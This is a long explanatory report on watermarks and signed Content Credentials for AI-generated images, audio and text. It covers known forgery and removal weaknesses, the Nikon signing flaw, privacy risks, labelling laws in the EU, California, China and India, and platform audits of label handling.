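Forgery is a serious weakness of the noise-based watermarks. In a 2025 paper at the computer vision conference CVPR, Müller and colleagues used one watermarked picture and an unrelated generator to add the watermark to existing photographs and to generate new pictures that carried it. In their example, a forged watermark makes the detector attribute a photograph of the moon landing to an AI service and its customer Alice. Forgers could use the same method to blame Alice for an illegal picture. A stricter detection threshold did not solve the problem. The attack works because different generators, when run in reverse, recover similar noise from the same picture. The method could also remove the watermarks.

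Forgers can also learn a watermark from many pictures if it adds the same pattern to all of them. Averaging the pictures cancels out their contents and leaves the pattern. Pei Yang and colleagues tested this on twelve schemes in *Can Simple Averaging Defeat Modern Watermarks?*, also presented at NeurIPS in 2024. They could remove watermarks that didn't adapt to the picture and forge some of them, including Tree-Ring. Schemes that adapt the pattern to each picture resisted much better, which supports Google's decision to train SynthID that way. That protection is incomplete, though, if the developer's claim about inserting SynthID is right.

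Suppose a photographer publishes a genuine picture of police beating a protester. An official who wants to discredit it could circulate a copy with a forged watermark and invite everyone to run it through a public checker. The photographer could point to the clean original, but the official would reply that someone had removed the watermark. An earlier-dated copy or a signed record from the camera would be better evidence.

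The official may not need to forge a watermark. If the official retouches one corner of the photograph with an AI editing tool, the tool adds a genuine watermark, and the checker correctly reports that AI made or edited the picture. Many people would take this to mean that the beating never happened.

Gowal and colleagues propose a second check against forgery. The company would store a fingerprint of every picture its models produce, and accept a watermark only if the picture also matched a stored fingerprint. That would expose the forged copy but not the retouched one, because the company's own tool produced it. Storing fingerprints is expensive, and a bigger collection gives more false matches, so the company would have to delete old fingerprints. It could then no longer use this check on the pictures they came from.

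### Sound

Compression is a particular problem for audio watermarks because it discards sounds that listeners can't hear, and watermarks are meant to be inaudible. *How Robust Is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?*, by Yizhu Wen and colleagues (2025), tested nine schemes with public code against 22 kinds of distortion in 109 variants, including ordinary signal processing, physical effects and processing by AI models. None of the schemes survived every distortion.

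That is a demanding standard, since a watermark that fails only under severe distortion would still be detectable in most copies. The study also leaves out SynthID, whose audio code is not public. Google's and OpenAI's audio watermarks may therefore be sturdier than the ones tested, but there is much less public evidence for them than for SynthID in still pictures. Even a sturdy watermark would help someone who answers a call from a cloned voice only if the phone or the network checked the sound during the call.

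### Generators that anyone can run

All of this concerns pictures and recordings from companies that want to mark them. Someone who runs an open-weight image generator on their own computer can skip a watermark that a separate encoder adds at the end. They can also avoid Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading watermarks, which are embedded in the starting noise, because they control that noise.

Researchers have therefore tried to build the watermark into the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In 2023, Pierre Fernandez and colleagues published Stable Signature, a method that retrains the last part of a diffusion model, which turns the model's internal representation into pixels. Every picture then comes out marked, with no separate watermarking step for the user to skip. In one test, the detector still recognised more than 90% of pictures cropped to a tenth of their original area.

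But a person who has the weights can also change them. In *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024), Yuepeng Hu and colleagues trained a model further to remove its watermark and kept the quality of its pictures. An attacker has to do this only once, because every picture the model makes afterward is unmarked. Gowal and colleagues expect removal to be particularly easy if a company publishes its encoder or decoder, and they list better security for open models among the unsolved problems. Even a watermark that survived retraining would cover only models released with it, and people already have copies of many generators that never had one.

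## What do signed Content Credentials prove?

The photographer whose picture shows police beating a protester could answer the official more easily if the camera had signed the picture when it was taken. Content Credentials are the main open standard for these signed records. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) develops the standard, and its steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony.

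A credential can record that a camera took a picture, that someone edited it, or that an AI system generated it. In the last case, it serves as a mark of AI-generated content. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all attach credentials to their AI-generated content, according to IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026). IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, also lists Canon, Leica, Sony and Google among the makers of cameras or phones that can sign ordinary photographs.

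### From camera to newsroom

The basic unit is the manifest, a packet of data usually stored inside the file. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, divides it into assertions, a claim and a signature. An assertion is a single statement, such as the camera's model or the time of capture. One assertion contains a hash of the picture. The camera hashes every assertion, lists these hashes in the claim, and signs the claim with its secret key.

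Suppose the photograph's hash is 7c1e (real ones are much longer) and the assertion containing it has the hash 52d0. Another assertion gives the time as 14:05 and has the hash a903. The claim lists 52d0 and a903, and the camera signs the claim. If the official changes the time to 16:05, that assertion's hash no longer matches the a903 in the claim. If the official also changes the claim to match, the camera's signature is no longer valid. If even one pixel changes, the picture's hash no longer matches 7c1e.

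The camera, or a program that handles the file later, can also send a hash of the signature to a time-stamping authority. The authority adds the current time and signs the result, which shows that the signature existed by then. The camera's own clock is weaker evidence because its owner can set it to any time.

The photographer then crops and brightens the picture, and a newspaper publishes it. Each step adds a manifest, and the earlier ones stay in the file.

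| Step | What the new manifest records | Who signs | Link to the earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Capture by a camera, model, time, perhaps location; hash of the original | The camera | None |
| Editing program | Crop and brightening; hash of the edited picture | The program | Hash of the camera's manifest |
| Newsroom | Publication and caption; hash of the published picture | The publishing tool, and the newspaper for its name and caption | Hash of the program's manifest |

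After the crop, the camera's hash of the original no longer matches the picture in the file. A reader's software can still confirm that the camera signed its manifest, but it has to rely on the editing program's record that the original matched that manifest and that cropping and brightening were the only changes. An untrustworthy program anywhere in the chain therefore makes the whole chain untrustworthy.

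Under C2PA's current rules, only hardware and software can sign manifests, so the newspaper separately signs an identity assertion inside the manifest. The certificate it uses costs from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars or euros a year. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers so that checkers can recognise these certificates. IPTC confirms that a publisher produces journalism, but does not judge whether the journalism is good or true.

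### What a checker verifies

When a reader uploads the published photograph to a checking site, the software works through the manifests. Version 2.0 of the specification from C2PA puts the steps in this order:

1. Find the newest manifest and the claim inside it.
2. Check the signature on the claim.
3. Check the time stamp.
4. Find out whether the issuer has revoked the signer's certificate.
5. Compare each assertion with its hash in the claim.
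6. Check the manifests of the earlier versions.
7. Calculate the hash of the picture and compare it with the one in the newest manifest.

None of these steps checks the picture for traces of AI. They also don't establish whether the signer is trustworthy, since anyone can create a pair of keys and a certificate at home. The official could generate a picture of the protester attacking the police, attach an assertion that a camera took it, and sign the claim. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) therefore calls a result "valid" if the credential and the content are intact, and "trusted" if the signer is also on the C2PA Trust List. The official's picture would be valid but not trusted, and few readers are likely to know the difference.

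Companies get their products' certificates onto the trust list through a conformance programme, which C2PA launched in June 2025. It assesses products that create or check credentials, and the authorities that issue certificates. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest.

C2PA and independent researchers disagree about how much certification proves. C2PA describes it as an independent signal that a product implements the standard correctly and meets a minimum level of security. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) object that certification relies largely on companies' own reports and doesn't include an examination of the product's functions or source code. They analysed an early version of the programme,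 so the rules may have become stricter. But they also found that conforming checkers gave contradictory verdicts on the same file, which a thorough assessment should have prevented.

### What a trusted result means

A trusted result shows that a recognised signer made the statements about the file, and that the protected parts of the file have not changed since. In the photographer's case, that would be good evidence against the claim that AI made the picture, because the official would have to explain how a camera came to sign it.

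A signature covers only the protected parts of a file. The standard lets a signer leave some bytes out of the hash, partly so that people can delete private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves out the GPS location. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a signed Pixel photograph, and a checker that conforms to the standard displayed the false location without a warning. IPTC tells publishers that modifying signed content "in any way" invalidates the signature, which is too strong if readers take "content" to include every detail stored with the picture.

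A trusted credential also doesn't show that the scene is what it appears to be. The protester and the police could be actors, or the photograph could be real but ten years older than the caption implies. Even the credential's statement about how someone made the picture may be false. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated that an image can carry a valid manifest asserting human authorship while a watermark in its pixels identifies it as AI-generated. Both checks pass because neither uses the other's result. A tool that reads both could at least report the conflict.

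A file without a credential may be genuine. Most cameras and phones in use predate the standard, and many platforms strip metadata from uploads. C2PA advises people to treat content with missing credentials cautiously, and IPTC hopes that a missing credential will one day be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. People might then doubt a bystander's genuine video of a beating because it was filmed on an old phone. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* also warns that the lack of C2PA metadata can count against a file.

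### The Nikon that signed a flying pug

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released a software update that let its Z6III camera sign photographs, a service aimed mainly at media organisations and at creators whose work has to be highly trustworthy. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw that made the camera sign a picture from another camera that had no certificate. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he later got it to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane. The camera signed an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen.

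The pug's credential would have passed six of the seven checks above. The signature came from a real Nikon camera with a real certificate, and nobody had altered the file after signing. The remaining check, for revoked certificates, could have caught it only after Nikon revoked them.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. New users could no longer install certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which would delete the certificate. Later that month Nikon told users it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, and that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

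Revoking a certificate stops forgeries only in tools that check for revocation. PetaPixel found that the available checking tools did not do this by default. When someone switched that check on, Horshack's forgeries failed verification. Golaszewski and colleagues report that the certificate was revoked in November 2025, but that Adobe's checker still showed the signature as valid more than six months later. Another conforming checker showed it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

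C2PA made checking for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy. The standard only allows software to check by asking the issuer online about a particular certificate, which may reveal to the issuer whose photographs people are looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend downloading a list of all revoked certificates instead, which wouldn't reveal the one being checked, but the specification forbids such lists. The privacy concern is reasonable, but making the check optional leaves readers exposed to forgeries, and the lists would offer a more private way to check.

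Even if every tool had checked for it, revocation could not have separated the forgeries from the honest photographs. When a thief steals a key on a known date, time stamps can show which pictures were signed before the theft and can still be trusted. But the Z6III had its flaw from the first day, so there was no safe period, and honest photographers lost their proof too. They can still use other evidence, such as the original files and witnesses. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could. Revocation does not fix the camera's flaw, however, and Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) noted that the service was still disabled a year after the launch.

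### Screens, stolen keys and dishonest signers

A working camera can still photograph an AI image on a screen. Every assertion in the credential would then be correct, because a real camera did take a picture at that time and place. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* is meant to prevent this by checking that the subject was three-dimensional. As of December 2026, the service covers only still images. A depth check also can't detect a staged scene, such as one with an actor dressed as a policeman.

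Someone who steals a signing key, or takes control of the device that holds it, can sign anything. Keys are harder to protect in cameras than in banks, because a bank keeps its keys on guarded servers, while a camera's key is in a device owned by the person who may want to cheat. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026), published in August 2026, includes an AI-generated image with a credential from a phone camera app that holds the conformance programme's highest security rating. So a high rating makes forgery harder but doesn't rule it out.

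Dishonest signers can mislead people without any technical skill. A newspaper with a genuine certificate can sign a staged picture or write a false caption, and the checker will report the result as trusted. The signature still helps, because the newspaper can't later deny having published the picture. Readers who know the newspaper's reputation can take it into account, but a certificate from an unfamiliar publisher gives them little basis for judging the picture.

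Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on the standard for high-stakes uses such as journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They call it a promising idea, and they criticise how the specification combines its parts more than the underlying cryptography. RAND, a US research organisation, has published a commentary entitled *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*. *Digital Provenance*, a technology review by the consultancy Rubinlake, cites it as a warning against expecting too much of these systems.

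The coalition answers, in part, that the standard was never meant to establish truth, and its guidance concedes that no single technique is sufficient. IPTC is only partly right that recent versions have addressed problems in the early specification. Golaszewski and colleagues found some of their suggestions in version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro, but say that version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of their remaining concerns. They also accuse advocates of overstating in public what the technology delivers, and the coalition's narrow technical definition doesn't help readers who have seen only the advertising.

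Signed Content Credentials can be good enough for everyday use. A credential from a well-run newsroom makes it easier to recognise a doctored copy of its photographs, and most people who doctor a photograph will not know how to get a camera to sign it. But a court or an election authority has to expect skilled and motivated forgers, and should also ask for the original file and other evidence.

### Recovering a lost credential

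Signed metadata disappears when someone takes a screenshot. C2PA therefore allows "durable" credentials, which add a watermark, a fingerprint or both, and keep a copy of the manifest in an online database.

With a watermark, the newspaper hides an identifying number in the pixels before publication. If a reader later finds a screenshot, the checker reads the number, looks it up in the database and retrieves the manifest. With a fingerprint, the software calculates a short description of how the picture looks and searches the database for a similar one, so nothing has to be hidden in the picture. Unlike a hash, this description changes little after compression or a slight crop.

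The retrieved manifest still has a valid signature, but its hash of the picture will not match the screenshot. So the signature proves what the newspaper stated, and only the watermark or fingerprint connects that statement to the copy on the reader's screen. Someone who can forge the watermark could attach the newspaper's genuine credential to a different picture. IPTC suggests storing a small copy of the original. Comparing the two would reveal a completely different picture, but might not reveal a changed number on a police badge.

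Fingerprints also produce chance matches. If a fingerprint wrongly matched one unrelated picture in a billion, a search through ten billion stored pictures would return about ten wrong results. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* concludes that a watermark linked to a manifest can support high-confidence checks, but a fingerprint cannot. The Decoder's *Microsoft’s research argues AI media authentication doesn’t work reliably yet* reports that forty of the combinations of metadata, watermark and fingerprint that Microsoft considered gave lower confidence or no reliable conclusion. Microsoft recommends that public tools show only high-confidence results and leave the rest to forensic specialists. This would prevent some false alarms, but the tools would then give no answer for many genuine pictures.

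Most watermarks are proprietary, so a checker has to query every registered watermark system to find out whose watermark a picture carries. Adobe has published its TrustMark watermark as an open specification that any company can use. But IPTC warns that anyone who reads the specification can work out how to remove it from a picture, so the watermark protects only against accidental loss.

### Privacy

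Recording the exact time and place in a photograph's manifest can make the photograph more convincing, but it can also endanger the photographer, because the police may be able to work out who took it. The World Privacy Forum points out that C2PA, in its own study of potential harms, acknowledges that use of the tools "may result in human rights violations". C2PA also warns in the study that governments might misuse the system and that deleted information "may still be accessible" in some cases.

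The danger also extends to people who don't choose to identify themselves. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) describes a scenario from WITNESS, a human rights group that generally supports AI transparency rules. A documentary filmmaker uses software with Content Credentials because her distributors require it, and she gave her name, email address and country when she installed it. She later films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to send it anonymously to investigative reporters. Her software's record might reveal who she is, even though she never used AI.

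The coalition answers that people should be able to choose whether to include such information, and that the standard lets them delete sensitive assertions. But the filmmaker had little choice, since she needed the software to sell her films. The World Privacy Forum also notes that some types of assertion cannot be deleted and that products may override the coalition's privacy guidance. IPTC, which supports the standard, concedes that many tools do not yet implement deletion well.

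Until they do, IPTC advises newsrooms to strip every earlier manifest at publication and add a new one containing only what the newspaper will vouch for. This protects the photographer but discards the camera's signature. The public then has only the newspaper's word that a camera took the picture, and the official can accuse the newspaper of inventing it. The newspaper could keep the signed original and show it to a court or an independent expert, but that would do less to help readers.

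The consultant Paul Reinitz, quoted by IPTC, argues that complete anonymity and verified authenticity are incompatible. That is true if authenticity means knowing who took the picture. But a maker could in principle give its cameras interchangeable certificates, which would show that one of them took the picture without showing whose. Durable credentials make anonymity harder, since a photographer who deletes the metadata before posting may not realise that a watermark still leads to a full copy in somebody's database.

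### How long the proof lasts

Arizona's Secretary of State tested Content Credentials in a pilot programme. Golaszewski and colleagues found that one image from the pilot passed a check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. US law requires officials to keep certain election records for 22 months, so a credential might fail before that period ends.

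Time stamps are meant to solve this. If a trusted authority confirms that a signature existed before the certificate expired, a checker can keep accepting the signature indefinitely. IPTC says the standard now requires secure time stamps. But nothing in the signed part of a manifest refers to its time stamp, and Golaszewski and colleagues showed that someone can replace the time stamp unnoticed. An honest authority would supply only the current time, so it is easier to make an old photograph look newer than to make a new one look old. A later time stamp could still hurt a photographer who has to prove that their picture came first.

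Content Credentials also depend on signature algorithms that nobody can break. IPTC points out that the same technology has protected internet banking for many years, but no attacker had a powerful quantum computer during that time. Cryptographers based the newer US post-quantum standards on different mathematical problems, which they expect to be hard even for such a computer.

Version 2.2 of the C2PA specification permits only signatures based on RSA or elliptic curves, both of which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. IPTC's July 2026 outline of plans for the standard includes support for more file formats and wider adoption, but not post-quantum signatures.

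If someone broke the signing algorithm, a forger could calculate a camera's secret key from its public key and sign anything with it. New cameras could switch to a stronger algorithm, but older genuine photographs would look no different from new forgeries. One possible safeguard in the standard is a manifest that C2PA describes as "proof of existence" for a file at a given time. A newspaper could add one to every photograph in its archive, using a time-stamping authority that signs with a post-quantum algorithm, but it would have to do so before anyone could forge the old signatures.

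## Which laws require AI content to be marked?

Laws in China, India, the EU and California require AI companies to mark some of their output. For years before these laws, most companies could choose whether to add a watermark or Content Credentials. China's labelling measures took effect in September 2025 and India's rules in February 2026, while the EU and California both set a start date of 2 August 2026. The laws differ on whether viewers must see a label and on who is responsible if a label is missing.

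### Who marks and who labels in the EU

Suppose an advertising agency in Berlin uses a video generator to make a clip of a famous footballer recommending a mattress, without the player's involvement. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires the generator's provider to put a machine-readable mark in the clip and make sure people can detect it. Article 50(4) requires the agency, as the deployer, to label the clip because it is a deepfake. Deepfakes are AI-made or AI-altered pictures, sound or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Each company must meet its own obligation even if the other has already complied.

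The deployer's duty is much narrower for text, covering only AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. It doesn't apply if a human has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) give the example of a newspaper's AI-generated summary, which needs no label if an editor has checked it. A website that posts unreviewed AI articles on EU policy does need one, and a quick grammar check doesn't count as a review. Media companies can use their existing editorial procedures to qualify for the exemption, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. An unlabelled newspaper article may therefore still be mostly written by AI.

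Private individuals don't have to label anything they make for purely personal purposes. The Commission applies this even to deepfakes that people post on social media, so a fan who made the footballer clip at home for fun could share it without a label. The generator's mark would then be the only sign that the clip is fake. This is a large gap, because a clip made for fun can spread as far as an advertisement.

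Article 50(5) requires the information to be clear and to reach people no later than their first exposure to the content. The agency's label must so appear at the start of the clip, and again later if viewers are likely to join halfway through. For a hidden mark, the Commission defines first exposure as the moment someone opens a detector to check the clip. A provider can therefore comply even if no viewer learns that AI made the clip.

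Providers need not mark the output of tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied, and systems that the law authorises for fighting crime are exempt. The guidelines also exclude single words, image captions, messages that only machines read, and source code, including its comments. The disagreement over how well code can carry a watermark therefore matters little for EU law.

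### Dates, fines and supervisors

An amending law, which Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* calls the AI Omnibus, gave systems already on the market on 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. The agency had no grace period for its labels. Nobody has to go back and mark content made before August, but AI text on public matters needs a label if it was generated in July and published in September.

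The grace period ended three days ago, too recently for any authority to have investigated a provider that missed it. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) describes a ban that took effect the same day on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for a missing mark. Marking such images would do little for the victims, who suffer even when every viewer knows the images are fake.

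The maximum fine for a missing mark or label is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, the same as for failing to disclose that a chatbot is an AI. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For start-ups the lower figure applies, so one with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000, which may be less than the cost of building a good watermark and detector.

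The Commission's AI Office supervises companies that build both the model and the product, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, and national authorities supervise most others. Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that a company that builds an app on someone else's model can be the provider who has to mark the output. The company may use the model maker's watermark, but it remains responsible if that watermark is inadequate.

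### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act doesn't prescribe a method. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (June 2026) is meant to show companies how to meet the Act's duties without adding to them. Six independent experts, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, drafted it and concluded that for most content no single technique yet satisfies the Act.

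Signatories therefore mark pictures, sound and video with both digitally signed metadata and a hidden watermark that can survive a screenshot. The same rule covers text in files that can hold metadata, such as PDFs and Word documents. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer pasted into an email, can't hold metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Signatories have to watermark such text when it is longer than 200 tokens, although detection is still unreliable at that length.

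They must also offer a free detector. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use, but they must never charge regulators, journalists, researchers or civil society groups. The detector must not keep uploaded files. On request, it must supply a digitally signed copy of its result, with the time and a hash of the file. This record could matter in a dispute, because a company may later change its detector, as Google did after Full Fact's investigation.

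Text is again an exception. Bontcheva and colleagues allow companies to restrict text detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need, because an unreliable result could mislead the public. The restriction must end once better detectors are available, but the Code sets no date. This is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, in which the Commission insists that a mark without a detector is not enough and that people who may see the content should have access to one. Those people include anyone who receives a suspicious email and is not a verified expert.

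Signatories also promise not to supply, promote or advertise tools whose purpose is to circumvent marks, and to write terms of use that forbid tampering with metadata. For open-source systems, a note in the documentation is enough. These promises have limited effect, since the sellers of removal tools are unlikely to sign. Ordinary chatbots often remove a text's watermark when asked to paraphrase it, but the promises don't cover them because that isn't their purpose.

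### Four tests without a pass mark

Article 50(2) requires marks and detectors to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as technically feasible. Bontcheva and colleagues turn these requirements into criteria that a company can test, and they judge all the company's marks together rather than one by one.

A solution is effective if ordinary people can get the detector's result and understand it. The Code has no numerical measure for this, but a company may test it with a panel of users. To measure reliability, the company checks how often its detector is wrong on unaltered content of varied length and subject, including material its own system did not make.

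To show robustness, the company repeats those measurements after the content has changed. The Code's list of typical changes includes compression, screenshots, cropping, swapped words, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and printing a picture and scanning it. The company also has to test against attempts to remove or forge the mark, but it chooses which attacks are plausible enough to include.

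With interoperability, people shouldn't have to guess which company's detector to try. Signed metadata already has an open standard. For watermarks, signatories have until 2 February 2027 to provide a solution. They can adopt a common way of sending queries to the right detector, add a publicly readable signpost that names the detector, build a shared detector, or use another method that works equally well.

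The signpost reduces false alarms, an advantage the Code doesn't mention. Suppose ten companies each run a detector with a false positive rate of 1%. If someone checks a genuine photograph with all ten and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. A signpost that points to a single detector avoids most of this risk, although a forger could add a false signpost.

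None of the tests has a pass mark. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test against their own benchmarks and good industry practice, and the authorities can review the results. The choice of test can decide the outcome, as Google's comparison of image watermarks showed, so two companies can both report that their marks are robust but mean different things. The Commission planned two task forces of signatories for September 2026, and the AI Office may endorse common benchmarks after consulting them.

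### Does the duty outrun the technology?

The AI industry's main objection is that the law requires something nobody can yet build. The evidence supports this for text. The Code lists paraphrasing and word swaps as typical changes, but SynthID-Text rarely survived paraphrasing in tests, and OpenAI's watermark often failed after words were swapped.

The regulators reply that the Act requires only what is feasible. The Commission states in its guidelines that a provider need not use a solution that nobody has developed or brought to market, and that "state of the art" means accepted good practice rather than the latest experimental techniques. Feasibility depends partly on the cost of a technique but not on the resources of a particular company, so a small provider can't argue that a technique is infeasible just because it can't afford it.

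Another complaint is that watermarks make AI writing worse. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Bontcheva, responding to this complaint, told the news site Euractiv that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the drafters discussed a threshold with the major providers and set it at 200 tokens. This claim about quality is plausible for the schemes that Anthropic and OpenAI chose, but the Code doesn't require distortion-free watermarks, and a crude one could harm longer texts too.

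Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, defends the rules by saying that Europeans have "a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The feasibility clause is a fair answer to companies that fear fines for failing to do the impossible. It is less reassuring for the public, because a company can comply by using a text watermark that light editing removes and that the public has no means of checking.

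### Who has signed

The European Commission's list of signatories, last updated on 18 November 2026, contains 266 organisations. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 signed the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, the image company Black Forest Labs and the video avatar company Synthesia. Many of the deployers are small firms, advertising agencies and news sites, but the European Court of Auditors and the National Bank of Romania also signed.

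Amazon, Apple, xAI, Adobe, Midjourney, ElevenLabs, ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Companies that have not signed may still mark their content. Adobe, for example, attaches Content Credentials, and Apple and ElevenLabs are SynthID partners. The Act still applies to companies outside the Code. The Commission expects them to explain how they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's, and warns that they may face more requests for information. Authorities can count a signature in a company's favour when setting a fine, but it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

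### California, China and India

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), passed in 2024, applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must offer a free detector and put a hidden disclosure in pictures, video and sound, though text doesn't need one. They must also give users the option of adding a visible label. The civil penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If the Berlin agency moved to Los Angeles, this law would not make it label the footballer clip, but other laws might, such as those on false advertising.

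A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the start of these duties from January to August 2026 and added others for more companies. From January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data they find in a file and may not knowingly remove it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let owners choose to record where a picture came from.

China's measures require AI services to add a hidden label to the file's metadata, naming the service that made the content, and a visible or audible label wherever the content, including text, could confuse or mislead the public. Platforms must check uploads for the metadata and add their own notice when they find it. If they find none but detect signs of AI, they must label the item as suspected AI content. People who post AI content must declare it, including private individuals whom EU law exempts.

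A user in China can ask an AI service for a copy without the visible label. The service may provide one if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. Film-makers can therefore get a clean copy, and the authorities can use the record to trace anyone who misuses one, as well as satirists.

India's rules cover realistic pictures, sound and video of people or events, but not text. Services that let people create such content must label it prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata or a similar identifier. The government dropped an earlier proposal that the label fill at least 10% of the picture. Large social media companies must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer. A company that knowingly allows violations can lose its protection from liability for what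 users post, which could cost a large platform far more than a fixed fine.

| | Who must act | Is a visible label compulsory? | Who answers for removal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers and professional deployers | For deepfakes and some unreviewed text | Signatories promise not to supply removal tools; the Act has no general ban for users |
| California | Large AI providers; platforms from 2027; camera makers from 2028 | No, the user chooses | Licensees that disable the marks; from 2027, platforms that knowingly strip them |
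| China | AI services, platforms, app stores and users | Yes, where content could mislead | Anyone who maliciously deletes, alters, forges or hides a label, or supplies tools for it |
| India | Services that create or spread realistic synthetic media | Yes | Services that let users remove the label or metadata |

China's rules do the most to help people who cannot check for themselves, because they require the label to be shown directly to people and make it an offence for anyone to remove it. They also rely on platforms monitoring uploads and services keeping records of their users, which would be harder to reconcile with anonymous speech in other countries. California's law places the fewest demands on ordinary users and will do little for viewers until the platform duties begin.

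### Whom the law can reach

All these laws work best against large companies that have staff, customers and money where the laws apply. A handful of these companies run the most popular chatbots and image generators, so a regulator that persuades ten of them can affect a great deal of content. A law can also affect content in other countries. Anthropic watermarks its text worldwide because of a European rule, though OpenAI limited its default rollout to the EU.

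The rules are harder to enforce against foreign services. EU duties apply to any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever it is based, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. But a fine does little to deter an anonymous website operator with no office or bank account in Europe. National authorities could try to get the service blocked or removed from app stores, but a similar one can open under another name.

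The EU's marking duty only partly covers open-weight models. According to the Commission, a complete AI system has to mark its output even if it is free and open-source, but a model published only as a component does not. A company that builds an app on such a model becomes responsible for marking. A hobbyist who runs the model at home has no duty to label the results, and authorities seem unlikely to pursue them for the missing mark. The Commission can only encourage developers to build marks into the models they publish.

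California tries to close this gap by regulating the websites where people download models. From January 2027, AB 853 bars these sites from knowingly offering a generative AI system that doesn't add the required disclosures. This could make unmarked generators harder to find. But the ban applies only when a site knows that a system doesn't add them, copies will remain available on sites abroad, and users can retrain a downloaded model to remove its watermark, as Hu and colleagues did with Stable Signature.

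Criminals are the least likely to comply, since a gang that already risks prison for fraud won't add a label to avoid a fine. The law could still affect some of them indirectly, through their AI provider, because the scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed relied on ChatGPT. But those workers are in Southeast Asia, outside OpenAI's default watermark rollout. Even in Europe, a message of fewer than 200 tokens would not need a watermark.

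## Do the marks reach the people who see the content?

Suppose the fan who made the footballer clip at home posts it on a social network without a label. Most viewers will learn that the clip is fake only if the platform reads the signed metadata or the watermark that the generator added, and then displays its own label.

### From upload to re-upload

The platform receives the original file with both marks intact, so upload is the best time to read them. The platform then compresses the clip into smaller versions for different screens and connection speeds. Like cropping, compression breaks the match between the video and its signed hash. The platform could add a new manifest, as an editing program does, but most platforms discard the metadata instead. If a viewer downloads the clip and posts it elsewhere, the second platform has only the watermark to read.

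For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. None kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed anything, and viewers had to open the video's description to find the words "Altered or synthetic content". One clip is too few to reliably estimate how often platforms remove or hide credentials, but the eight included platforms owned by Google, Meta and Microsoft, all on C2PA's steering committee.

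Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger audit that October. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms labelled 169 of the posts, or 33%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that the results depended on the generator, the platform and even the device used for the upload. One cause was that companies write different kinds of metadata. Meta AI used a field from an older photo standard instead of Content Credentials. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) reports that Instagram recognised some of those images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

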